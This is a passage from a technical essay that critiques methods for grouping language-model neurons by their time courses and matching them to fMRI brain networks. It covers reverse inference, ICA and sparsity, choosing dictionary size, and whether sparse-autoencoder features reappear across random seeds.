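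Another experiment in the same paper shows that a good fit can be misleading. Alammar trained simple classifiers to read each token's part of speech from BERT's hidden units. In the first layer, they were right 90.5% of the time, but classifiers trained on random labels scored only 9.1 percentage points lower, so most of that accuracy probably came from memorizing words. Two layers later, accuracy was slightly lower, at 87.3%, but the gap was 35.9 points, so accuracy alone would have pointed to the wrong layer. The ten factors have no comparable control.

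### Factorizing a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, because it's hard to judge a summary of a system that nobody understands. The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors from microscope images, so a simulation could give the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded these states while the chip started up three video games.

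For *Space Invaders*, they applied non-negative matrix factorization to the activity of all the transistors. They used six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. To map the chip, they coloured each transistor by the component where it had its largest value, which is essentially the rule Sun and colleagues used for neurons. Then they correlated the components with 25 signals with known purposes. Two components matched the two phases of the chip's clock. Another matched the read-write signal, which switches the processor between reading from memory and writing to it.

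These matches are correct, and someone who had never heard of a clock signal would learn something from them. But they explain very little about how the chip runs a game, which it does by fetching instructions, decoding them, and using the results to control circuits that, for example, add the numbers in two registers. Jonas and Kording conclude that the links to the clock and the read-write signal give no important insight into this process. The clock times the whole chip, so it accounts for a lot of the activity without being specific to any computation. A method that minimizes squared error will tend to pick up such shared influences early. Transformers have no clock, but word frequency, punctuation and position in the text could easily influence many neurons in the same way.

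Other results were more misleading. The activity of five transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none of them was directly related to brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip also had rhythms and a frequency spectrum much like those of brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. I find this last result a particular problem for the view that language models have brain-like groups, since it shows that a system with a very different design can produce brain-like measurements.

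The study is limited evidence about transformers. The recordings covered only the first moments of each game, so they may have missed many of the chip's functions, and Jonas and Kording suggest that methods that look for a hierarchy might do better. They also warn against generalizing from processors to brains, and a trained network differs from both. Still, it seems reasonable to expect a method to succeed first on a system we already understand. For transformers, that could be a small model built to carry out a known algorithm.

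### From the language network to the neurons

Sun and colleagues infer that a group of neurons is related to certain brain networks. It is tempting to go one step further and conclude that the neurons do what those networks do. Written out for atom 9 of Llama 3-8B, the argument is:

1. The language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas mostly studied in the left hemisphere, supports understanding and producing language.
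2. Atom 9 helps predict activity in the language network.
3. The neurons in group 9 follow atom 9.
4. Therefore, these neurons process language.

The conclusion that the neurons "process language" is vague. Every neuron in a language model takes part in processing text, so the conclusion is informative only if "process language" means something narrower, such as combining words into the meaning of a sentence. That narrower claim doesn't follow from the premises.

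An atom can predict a brain region's activity without sharing the region's function. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), a successful prediction can show that a brain region contains particular information. So if atom 9 predicts a voxel, the voxel's signal contains information about whatever atom 9 tracks, which could be sentence meaning or the speed of speech. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) criticizes studies for assuming that the brain activity a model predicts reflects the core processes of human language.

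*Does the brain represent words?* (2018) describes an attempt to decode brain activity into sentence vectors produced by neural networks trained for different tasks. Decoding worked better than chance for all but one of the networks. If networks trained for different tasks match the brain, a match doesn't show which task a network performs.

Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this general form of argument reverse inference. Researchers know from earlier studies that a brain area is active when people use some mental process. They then find the area active in a new study and conclude that people were using the process. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and the conclusion follows only if nothing else activates the area. In 2011, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists raised the same objection to a *New York Times* article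 that cited activity in the insula as evidence that people love their iPhones. They pointed out that several mental processes can activate the insula.

A reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem tells us how much:

odds after = odds before × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. Poldrack estimated it for Broca's area and language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons:

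| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, so the Bayes factor is about 2.3. If we were 50% confident that language was involved, seeing the area active should raise our confidence to 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

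The size of the region matters too. Poldrack's estimate used a cube 20 millimetres wide. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one, which is discouraging for maps that cover whole networks. But Poldrack suggests that a network of regions might be more selective than any single region.

We can do the same calculation for atoms, using invented numbers. Suppose 8 of the 64 atoms in a dictionary reflect the combining of words into sentence meaning, and 90% of these have brain maps that include the language network. Suppose 40% of the other 56 atoms match the network too, because it also responds to simpler properties of speech. We would then expect about 7 matches from the first group and 22 from the second, so only 24% of the matching atoms would reflect sentence meaning. If only 5% of the other atoms matched, the share would be 72%.

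So the result depends heavily on how often the other atoms match, which Sun and colleagues didn't estimate. The language network is among the most common networks in their maps. That could mean that many atoms reflect sentence meaning, but the network would also be common if it matched almost anything that varies over a story.

Even if atom 9 did reflect sentence meaning, one of its neurons could follow that pattern without contributing to it, like the disconnected hidden units above.

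### What independent component analysis selects for

Another problem is that a pattern's form depends on what the method is designed to find. Brain researchers have long argued about this with regard to independent component analysis (ICA), which Liu and colleagues also apply to transformer neurons. ICA's components are supposed to be independent, so it is natural to think of them as separate processes. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, work well on brain data because they find sparse components, in which only a few voxels are active.

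Daubechies and colleagues tested this on simulated maps of 100 by 100 voxels. Each of two components was active inside a rectangle and had only background activity elsewhere. The algorithms received two mixtures of the components and had to recover the originals. The researchers controlled whether the components were independent by moving one rectangle. For the components to be independent, a rectangle that covers 20% of the map, for example, must also cover 20% of the other rectangle.

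In one version, with rectangles covering 15% and 20% of the map, both algorithms failed when the components were independent but succeeded when the rectangles didn't overlap, which makes the components dependent. With rectangles of 4% and 5%, they succeeded at every overlap. FastICA showed some preference for independence with the larger rectangles, but the size of the rectangles mattered more for both algorithms.

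Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people who watched two flashing wedges on a disc. The algorithms were at most marginally better at separating the brain's responses when the wedges overlapped by the amount needed for independence. They usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active voxels a smaller share of the total.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the simulations had violated the algorithms' assumptions. In their usual settings, FastICA and Infomax assume that each component's values have one peak and heavy tails. Each simulated component included both a rectangular active region and its background, and when the rectangle was medium or large, the combined values had two peaks. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy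 the tails are, was also close to zero, as in a normal distribution.

Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with components that were independent in every case, and added a very large active region. The table gives the kurtosis of the two components and each algorithm's error, where 0 is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good. ICA-EBM is a newer algorithm that makes weaker assumptions.

| Active region | Excess kurtosis | FastICA | Infomax | ICA-EBM |
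|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

FastICA and Infomax did best with the very large region, where the components were least sparse. This is strong evidence against the claim that the two algorithms need few active voxels. But the table also shows that they failed on some independent components, so independence isn't enough for them to succeed.

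The two sides may disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Calhoun and colleagues point out that sparsity depends on what counts as zero. ICA normally subtracts the mean first, so if nearly all voxels are active, most values end up close to zero and the few inactive voxels stand out. In that sense, the map is sparse. FastICA and Infomax seem to find maps in which a few voxels differ greatly from the rest, whether those few are active or inactive. The reply doesn't repeat the experiment with the wedges, but that experiment was fairly weak evidence anyway because it had only three participants.

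Tülay Adalı, who co-wrote the reply, later helped combine the two ideas. In *Enhancing ICA Performance by Exploiting Sparsity*, Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz and Adalı say that assuming complete independence can be too restrictive in practice, and propose using sparsity as well.

The dispute is a reason to be careful about which results count as discoveries in transformers. When ICA or dictionary learning gives sparse results, that is partly because the method is designed to find them.

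### When the inference is useful

Defenders of brain-like groups can accept most of this. Poldrack considers reverse inference an imperfect tool that can suggest hypotheses for later experiments, and he doesn't want researchers to give it up. It becomes more useful if researchers know how often a match occurs without the process in question (the base rate) and follow it up with an intervention.

Brain researchers can estimate base rates from databases of published results. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) describes how two of these, Neurosynth and BrainMap, help estimate what a wide range of brain activations imply about mental processes. No such database exists for atoms, but researchers could shift each atom's time course along the story, so that it keeps its smoothness but no longer lines up with the words.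 They could then use the share of shifted atoms that still match the language network to estimate how often matches occur by chance. Atoms that match because they follow something simple, like the speed of speech, would need separate controls.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) ran controls of this kind on features from language models, using electrode and magnetic recordings instead of fMRI. The controls included shifted features and random features with the same smoothness. The real features did not beat both a simple baseline and the best control in any of 414 comparisons. The study is more useful as a model for how to test atoms than as evidence against them, because beating the best of eight kinds of control is a strict requirement. Also, only 35 of the comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity, which left few positive results for the controls to account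 for.

The invented example shows what an intervention could add. Looking for matches with the language network narrows 64 atoms down to about 30, and these include 7 of the 8 that reflect sentence meaning. Now suppose researchers mask each matching group, and that this damages the model's grasp of sentence meaning for 80% of the right groups and 10% of the others. They would be left with about 8 groups, of which 6 are right. Masking all 64 groups without looking at the brain first would leave about 12, of which 6 are right. So the brain maps would halve the work and improve the result, even though a match alone was weak evidence. (This assumes that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons.)

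Interventions can also mislead, as Jonas and Kording found when they disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while 186 others were necessary for only one game. Calling some of these *Donkey Kong* transistors would be misleading, because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that happen to matter for starting that game. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. That is easier with a language model, where researchers can use pairs of nearly identical prompts, as Han and colleagues did.

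## How many atoms to use, and whether the same ones come back

The groups that dictionary learning finds can depend on the number of atoms, k, and on the random starting point. If the neurons in a group are no longer grouped together when k goes from 64 to 80, or when someone reruns the same code from a different starting point, the group isn't much use even as a summary.

With too few atoms, neurons that respond differently are grouped together. Suppose some neurons peak mostly at the names of people and others mostly at the names of places, and the two kinds of time course have a correlation of 0.5. The best single atom for both is their average, which has a correlation of 0.87 with each kind and accounts for 75% of each neuron's variance. That looks like a decent fit, so you can't tell from it that the group contains two kinds of neurons.

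With too many atoms, dictionary learning splits neurons of the same kind into separate groups. For example, the neurons that respond most strongly to people's names all differ slightly, so using two nearly identical atoms for them instead of one can reduce the error a little. Each neuron is then grouped with the atom that fits it slightly better. The boundary between the two groups runs through a set of similar neurons, so a small change in the data can move it.

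In *TASTY*, Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) compared factorizations of real activations with three and eight components. They had trained language models to estimate how long computer programs take to run, and they applied non-negative factorization to the classification layers on top of one of these models, CodeBERT, as it processed a short Java program. Three components separated the start and end markers, the whitespace and the main body of the functions. Eight components also picked out access modifiers such as "public", identifier names, parentheses and individual functions. Both descriptions seem reasonable. Moudgalya and colleagues chose the number according to the length and complexity of the input, and they warn that separate runs can give dissimilar results.

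### The same penalty with very different fits

Sun and colleagues regard their fixed number of atoms, 64, as a limitation and suggest finding a suitable number for each model. Ren and colleagues used 128 and say only that they set such values by "standard practices and preliminary checks". Ecco's default is 10. Neither of the two brain studies reports results for any other number of atoms.

Both studies also set λ to 0.15, yet the average R² for neurons was about 0.5 in the Llama models, while the median was above 0.95 in the vision-language models. The number of neurons per atom can't fully explain this difference, because BERT had 144 neurons per atom, not so far from the 36 to 72 in the study by Ren and colleagues, and its average was only 0.60.

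The blood-response curve removes fast changes, so slow waves can describe most of what remains. By a rough calculation, 64 fixed sine and cosine waves would reconstruct about 87% of the variance of pure random noise convolved with the standard curve and sampled at 270 volumes. With 64 atoms learned from the data, the fit should be at least as good if nothing restricts the coefficients. Sun and colleagues' R² of 0.5 therefore suggests that something other than the size of the dictionary limited the fit, most likely the sparsity penalty, or perhaps a cap on the number of atoms per neuron.

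If each time course has a length of 1, the penalty can easily lower a neuron's R² even when the atoms could reconstruct it perfectly. With uncorrelated atoms and the version of the objective with the ½, the penalty shrinks the coefficient of each atom a neuron uses by λ = 0.15, which adds λ² = 0.0225 to the error. A neuron that spreads evenly over 20 atoms has a correlation of 0.22 with each, so its R² is 1 − 20 × 0.0225 = 0.55. If it spreads evenly over 45 atoms, every correlation is below 0.15, so all its coefficients and its R² are zero.

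By the same calculation, a neuron with an R² above 0.95 could use at most two atoms. Ren and colleagues print the formula without the ½, which raises the limit to eight. Perhaps so few atoms are enough to describe their neurons. But if they scaled the time courses to a standard deviation of 1 instead, the penalty had little effect, and a typical neuron may have used most of the 128 atoms. Assigning each neuron to the atom with the largest coefficient would then tell us very little.

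The length of the recording matters too, because a dictionary with at least as many atoms as there are volumes can reproduce any time course exactly, however many neurons there are. Ren and colleagues used film clips of one to about four minutes, with one volume per second. They don't say whether they factorized each clip separately or joined them. A two-minute clip factorized on its own would have 120 volumes, fewer than the 128 atoms.

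So two studies are not comparable just because they use the same λ or because one has a higher R². Reporting the average number of nonzero coefficients per neuron alongside R² would remove most of the ambiguity, with little extra work.

### Error curves and held-out entries

The simplest way to choose k is to try several values, plot the reconstruction error, and look for an elbow where the curve stops falling steeply. *MEA‐seqX*, which combines recordings of electrical activity with measurements of gene expression, uses 12 components because the error fell along one straight line before 12 and a flatter one after it.

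Often the plot has no clear elbow, or has several. Owen and Perry (2009) add in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* that such plots can be quite unreliable. The related plot for principal component analysis slopes downward even when the data have no structure, so a bend isn't good evidence of how many patterns the data contain.

Owen and Perry instead hide part of the matrix and test how well the rest predicts it. They hide a block, meaning some of the rows in some of the columns, and factorize only the part of the matrix that shares no row or column with it. The method then predicts the block from the factorization and the remaining entries. Here is an invented example with three neurons and three steps, where we hide neuron 1's value at step 1:

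| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (hidden) | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

We factorize the four values of neurons 2 and 3 at steps 2 and 3, and k = 2 fits them perfectly. To predict the hidden value, we find the mixture of neurons 2 and 3 that matches neuron 1 at steps 2 and 3. That mixture, 2.25 times neuron 2 minus neuron 3, gives exactly 5 and 4. At step 1, it gives 2.25 × 5 − 4 = 7.25, which is far too high.

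With k = 1, the factorization captures only that the neurons all stay between 4 and 5, and it predicts 4.66.

| k | Squared error on the four factorized values | Prediction | Squared error on the hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 4.66 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.25 | 5.06 |

The ordinary error keeps falling as k grows, but the error on the hidden value is lowest at k = 1. In a real analysis, we would hide many blocks in turn, add up the errors, and pick the k with the smallest total. With dictionary learning, we can learn the atoms from the visible neurons and steps, find a hidden neuron's coefficients from its visible steps, and extend the atoms to the hidden steps using the visible neurons.

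Owen and Perry found that hiding small blocks tends to give too large a k, and hiding large ones too small a k. In simulations with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, hiding half of each worked best and matched the best possible choice in all 60 cases.

Owen and Perry show that the method has more trouble when one side of the matrix is far longer than the other, and the neuron matrix for Llama 3-8B has about 485 columns for every row. Their real example closest to this shape is a set of gene measurements with 133 rows and 44,928 columns. The error fell quickly at first and then became almost flat. It was lowest at k = 41, but many other values of k did nearly as well. Simulated data of a similar shape didn't behave like this, so they suspect that the genes have many small sources of structure. That could well be true of neurons too.

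The method also tends to miss a pattern that only a few neurons share, because those neurons may all be hidden at once. If the recordings are smoothed, hiding single volumes makes the test too easy, because neighbouring volumes contain much of the same information. It would be better to hide whole stretches of the story.

Held-out prediction can show how many patterns are common enough to help predict other neurons, but it can't show that the activity a small dictionary leaves out is meaningless. With brain recordings and gene measurements, cross-validation is mostly a way to avoid fitting noise. A transformer has no measurement noise, because it gives the same activations every time it reads the same text, apart from rounding. The activity left out is therefore real, though few other neurons share it.

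Even with ordinary noise, the k that predicts best may not be the true number of patterns. In one of Owen and Perry's simulations, the matrix contained 50 equally strong patterns and a lot of noise, and the most accurate approximation used none of the patterns.

### Description length

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, choose the number of atoms, k, by finding the dictionary that gives the shortest complete description of the data. The description includes the atoms, the coefficients and the remaining errors, all measured in bits. A value with probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so common values take fewer bits. Adding atoms makes the dictionary longer but can shorten the description of the coefficients and errors. We compute the total length for each combination of k and sparsity and choose the combination with the smallest total.

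A larger dictionary could reduce the number of bits needed to encode each neuron. As a rough example, suppose each neuron uses five of 64 atoms. Identifying an atom takes six bits, and if we store each coefficient in eight bits, a neuron needs 5 × 14 = 70 bits. With 128 atoms, identifying one takes seven bits. If the larger dictionary lets each neuron use only four atoms at the same error, a neuron needs 4 × 15 = 60 bits.

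The 64 new atoms have 270 values each, so storing them at 16 bits per value takes 276,480 bits. In Llama 3-8B, each neuron's share of this is about 2 bits, and the description shrinks from 70 bits per neuron to 62. In BERT, each neuron's share is 30 bits, and the description grows from 70 bits per neuron to 90.

The same improvement in sparsity therefore justifies 128 atoms in Llama but not in BERT, which is an argument against using one k for both. This difference also shows that the criterion barely penalizes extra atoms when there are so many neurons, so it could easily lead to a dictionary too large for anyone to look through.

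With Ramírez and Sapiro's algorithms, which they describe as parameter-free, the user doesn't set k or the sparsity by hand. But the result still depends on the probabilities assigned to the coefficients and errors, and on rounding. If we round the errors coarsely, small ones become zero and fewer atoms are enough. For neurons, it isn't obvious which errors are small enough to ignore, since the model might be sensitive to some of them.

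### Stability as a criterion

Another way to choose k is to run the factorization many times at each value and pick one where the same atoms keep coming back. *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* does this with non-negative factorization. It matches the components of every pair of runs and averages their dissimilarity to get an instability score for each k.

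This suits the purpose because a group that depends on the random start can't be a fact about the model. If k is too small, different runs may merge different patterns, and if it is too large, they may split different ones, so the score can dip at a good value in between. But the lowest score isn't always the best choice. With k = 1, the single atom will usually be very stable because it has little freedom, but it is useless for grouping. A more sensible choice would be the largest k at which most atoms still reappear across runs.

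Stable atoms can also be wrong, because an algorithm with a strong bias will make the same mistake every time. For example, two patterns that always occur together in the text will merge in every run.

### Why k and λ belong together

These procedures are often run with λ fixed, but the best k depends on λ. Neuron 2 from the earlier example has the time course (2, 2, 1, 1). Atom 1 is active in the first half of the text and atom 2 in the second half, so together they can reproduce it exactly. We can still lower the objective by adding a third atom with the neuron's own shape, (2, 2, 1, 1)/√10, because one coefficient is then enough to represent the neuron.

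| λ | Cost with atoms 1 and 2 | Cost with the third atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 8.24 | 7.24 |

The saving is about nine times as large at λ = 3. So a strong penalty removes unnecessary atoms, but if k leaves room, it also encourages atoms that combine patterns the dictionary already has. When k is too small for such combinations, the same penalty instead drops the weaker part of each mixture, as it did for neuron 2.

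Searching over a grid of atom counts and sparsity penalties helps us avoid concluding that a model has 128 patterns when it has 64 and the penalty discourages mixing them. The description-length method handles this most naturally because it measures atoms and coefficients in the same unit.

### When a sparse factorization has one answer

Suppose every time course is a mixture of a few atoms from a true dictionary, plus some noise. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) prove that, for a probabilistic model of such data, the objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary with high probability. A local minimum is a solution that small changes can't improve, so this is close to a guarantee that dictionary learning finds the true dictionary. The result also allows for some outliers and for more atoms than time steps.

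Its conditions concern how similar the atoms are, how many of them each signal uses, how strong the noise is, and how many signals there are. Researchers measure similarity by coherence, the largest absolute correlation between any two atoms. In an earlier version of the work, *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012), the limit on coherence is inversely proportional to the number of atoms per signal. Intuitively, two very similar atoms can replace each other, and a signal that uses more atoms allows more of these swaps.

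Neuron data easily meet the requirement for many signals, with 131,072 time courses for learning 64 atoms, though the time courses aren't independent, particularly if the recordings come from the residual stream. Coherence is the bigger problem. Earlier we estimated that two unrelated smoothed time courses typically have a correlation of about 0.12. Among the 2,016 pairs of atoms, the most similar pair would have a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. If this correlation can be at most one over the number of atoms per neuron, ignoring constants, each neuron could use only two atoms. With 1,095 unsmoothed tokens, the largest chance correlation would be around 0.1, and each neuron could use about nine.

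These rough figures suggest that smoothing makes the atoms much harder to identify. Real atoms are probably more similar to each other than chance would predict, because they track the same story. Barez and colleagues expect the corresponding condition to fail for language model features, where they think high coherence is probably unavoidable.

We don't know whether neurons are mixtures of a few shared time courses, which is the most important condition and the hardest to check. If they aren't, there is no true dictionary to recover. Even if they are, the theorem guarantees only that a good solution exists near the true one, and an algorithm that starts elsewhere can settle on a different one. The 2012 paper describes extending local results to global ones as "challenging".

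### What happens to sparse autoencoders

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether time-course atoms from a transformer reappear, but there is good evidence on sparse autoencoders. Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) tried two random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights, and describes its training runs as robust to the choice of seed.

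Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the vectors that detect the two features and between the vectors that write them out. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In a smaller one for Pythia 160M, 42% were. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others.

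Many of the features without a partner were easy to interpret, so a convincing description doesn't mean that a feature will come back. Agreement fell with more features in the dictionary or more features active at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose also found that a penalty on absolute values gave more agreement than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features at each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used that penalty and smaller dictionaries, which partly explains why they found more than 90% of features shared.

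In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one run had a close match in another. The average was about 75%, but most features had a match either in nearly every other run or in almost none. The table compares methods, counting a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

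| Method | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute values | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on absolute values | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

At a similar fit of about 0.86, the penalty gives clearly more stable features than TopK but needs nearly three times as many at each token. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

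Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features occupy a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and that this region is much the same in every run, so the unstable features aren't simply noise. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in many different directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, while the others had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Many sets of directions can describe the points in a plane almost equally well, so each run found a different set. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

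They also repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, yet automatic explanations of them could still score highly. Repeating the run therefore revealed a problem that checking the explanations would have missed.

### Features that split and combine

Changing the dictionary's size causes a further problem. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using GPT-2 Small autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

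Adding a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one tended to reduce the error if its cosine similarity to every feature already there was below 0.7, because it supplied something the smaller dictionary had been missing. More similar features tended to increase the error because they duplicated existing information, so they had to replace existing features instead. Sometimes one feature had split into several narrower ones, but some features in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one and seemed to be combinations of them.

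Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with colored shapes. Three colors and three shapes need only six features, but then a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors this even though "blue square" adds nothing to "blue" and "square". The third atom for neuron 2 shows the same effect. To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

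They conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. That seems right for atoms too. Sixteen atoms might be best for an overview of a model and 200 for finding neurons to study individually, and neither has to be the correct number.

### How much of this applies to time-course atoms

The percentages for sparse autoencoder features don't apply to dictionary atoms. A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 might have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so its features are crowded and can easily replace each other. Sun and colleagues used only 64 atoms in about 270 dimensions. They also penalized absolute values, which is the more stable option for autoencoders. Both choices suggest that atoms should reappear more often than autoencoder features do.

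Smoothing, however, makes the same atoms less likely to come back. After the convolution, most of the variance fits into far fewer than 270 dimensions, perhaps 70, and 64 atoms in that space are closer to the crowded plane in the artificial data. If several atoms share a small region, each run may divide it differently. The combined fit to the neurons and the brain would hardly change, but the individual atoms, their neuron groups and their brain maps could all be different. The atoms I least expect to come back are the correlated ones that Ren and colleagues read as redundancy.

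We should expect common patterns to be more stable across training runs. In autoencoders, the unstable features tend to activate rarely, and Barez and colleagues describe the same general trend. An atom that thousands of neurons follow will probably reappear in a new run, but one that only 30 follow may not.

### Matching atoms between runs

The missing test for atoms is fairly cheap, because the model has to read the text only once. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds for autoencoders, and a version for atoms could go like this:

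1. Keep the recordings, normalization, k and λ fixed, and learn 20 dictionaries from different random starts.
2. For each pair of dictionaries, compute the correlation between every atom in one and every atom in the other. Take absolute values, because the signs are arbitrary (unless the coefficients had to be non-negative).
3. Pair the atoms one to one so that the sum of these correlations is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently.
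4. Count a pair as a match if its correlation is at least 0.7.
5. For each atom, report the share of other runs in which it has a match.
6. For each matched pair, report how many of the neurons in one group are also in the other.
7. Repeat all of this for several values of k and λ.

The one-to-one pairing in step 3 matters when a dictionary contains near copies. Suppose atom 1 has correlations of 0.90 and 0.85 with atoms a and b from another run, and atom 2 has correlations of 0.88 and 0.20. If we match each atom to its most correlated partner, both are matched to a, and it looks as if both have reappeared. The one-to-one pairing matches atom 1 to b and atom 2 to a, because this gives a total correlation of 1.73, while the reverse gives 1.10. If b weren't there, one of the two atoms would correctly stay unmatched. Paulo and Belrose found that the two approaches give almost the same results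 for autoencoders, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so the one-to-one pairing is mainly a precaution.

The cutoff of 0.7 comes from work on autoencoders, so it needs to be checked separately for smooth curves. If unrelated atoms typically have a chance correlation of 0.12, the best match among 64 of them would have a correlation of about 0.3, so 0.7 should be strict enough. Shifting the atoms of one run along the story and matching them again would test that estimate on the actual data.

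Step 6 is easy to forget. Two runs can produce the same atom but group some neurons differently, especially those with two nearly equal coefficients. With 64 groups of equal size, about 1.6% of a group's neurons would land in the matching group by chance. If 40% did, the atom would be reproducible but the group's membership only partly so, and it would be better to study only the neurons that stay together in most runs.

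If an atom has no match in the other run, we can test whether that run still covers the same region by reconstructing the atom from all of the run's atoms together. A high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because 64 slow waves can already reconstruct most of any smooth curve. We can again use the shifted atoms for comparison.

To compare dictionaries of different sizes, we have to drop the one-to-one rule, because one atom at k = 32 may correspond to two at k = 64. Leask and colleagues connect all features whose similarity is above the cutoff and examine the resulting clusters. An atom matched to two atoms in the larger dictionary has probably split, and two atoms matched to the same atom there have probably combined.

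The repeated runs can also produce a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the combined dictionary. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as a normal autoencoder and had far fewer unstable features. We could similarly keep the atoms that match in most of the 20 runs, hold them fixed, and recompute every neuron's coefficients. Some neurons would then fit poorly, and we would leave them ungrouped, which is more honest than assigning them to a group that would change in the next run.

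## Whether the patterns come from the model or from the stimulus and the processing

Atoms that reappear in every run can still come from the story or from how researchers process the recordings, rather than from anything the model learned. All the neurons respond to the same text, so anything that changes over the text can give thousands of them similar curves. For a spoken story like "Shapes", atoms could come from several sources that require no organization in the model.

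Word rate is one possible source of shared patterns, because the speaker talks quickly in some places and pauses in others. Sun and colleagues averaged each neuron's values over the tokens in a volume, so a volume with more tokens doesn't automatically get a higher value. But a long pause can leave a volume with no tokens, and they don't say what value it gets. If it gets zero, every neuron whose activation is usually far from zero jumps at the same moment, and a single atom can describe all these jumps. Sentence boundaries could have a similar effect, since full stops and opening words recur throughout the story.

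Neuron activity can also vary with position in the text, as some of Alammar's factors seemed to. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so Liu and colleagues split "Shapes" into segments of 411, 416 and 268 tokens in their 2023 study. If a neuron becomes more active at later positions, its activity would rise through each segment and drop at the two points where the researchers cut the text.

Slow drift could also explain the patterns. The topic of a story changes gradually, and the activations may too. The brain recordings also drift. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* mentions a finding that the fMRI signal starts with a ramp when people listen to stories. A model that encodes position could predict this ramp without matching anything about language.

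Finally, researchers add structure themselves when they convolve the time courses with the blood-response curve.

### How smoothing makes unrelated curves alike

Take two neurons that each respond to a single word of the story. Unless both words fall in the same volume, their time courses have a correlation of about zero. After the convolution, the correlation depends on how far apart the words are. With the standard curve and one volume every 1.5 seconds, it comes to roughly this:

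| Time between the words | Correlation after smoothing |
|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 0.88 |
| 3 seconds | 0.60 |
| 4.5 seconds | 0.31 |
| 6 seconds | 0.10 |

The speaker says about seven words in three seconds, so two neurons with a correlation of 0.60 could respond to completely different words, and dictionary learning could easily put them in the same group. At this resolution, neurons that share an atom can have little in common beyond being active in the same few seconds.

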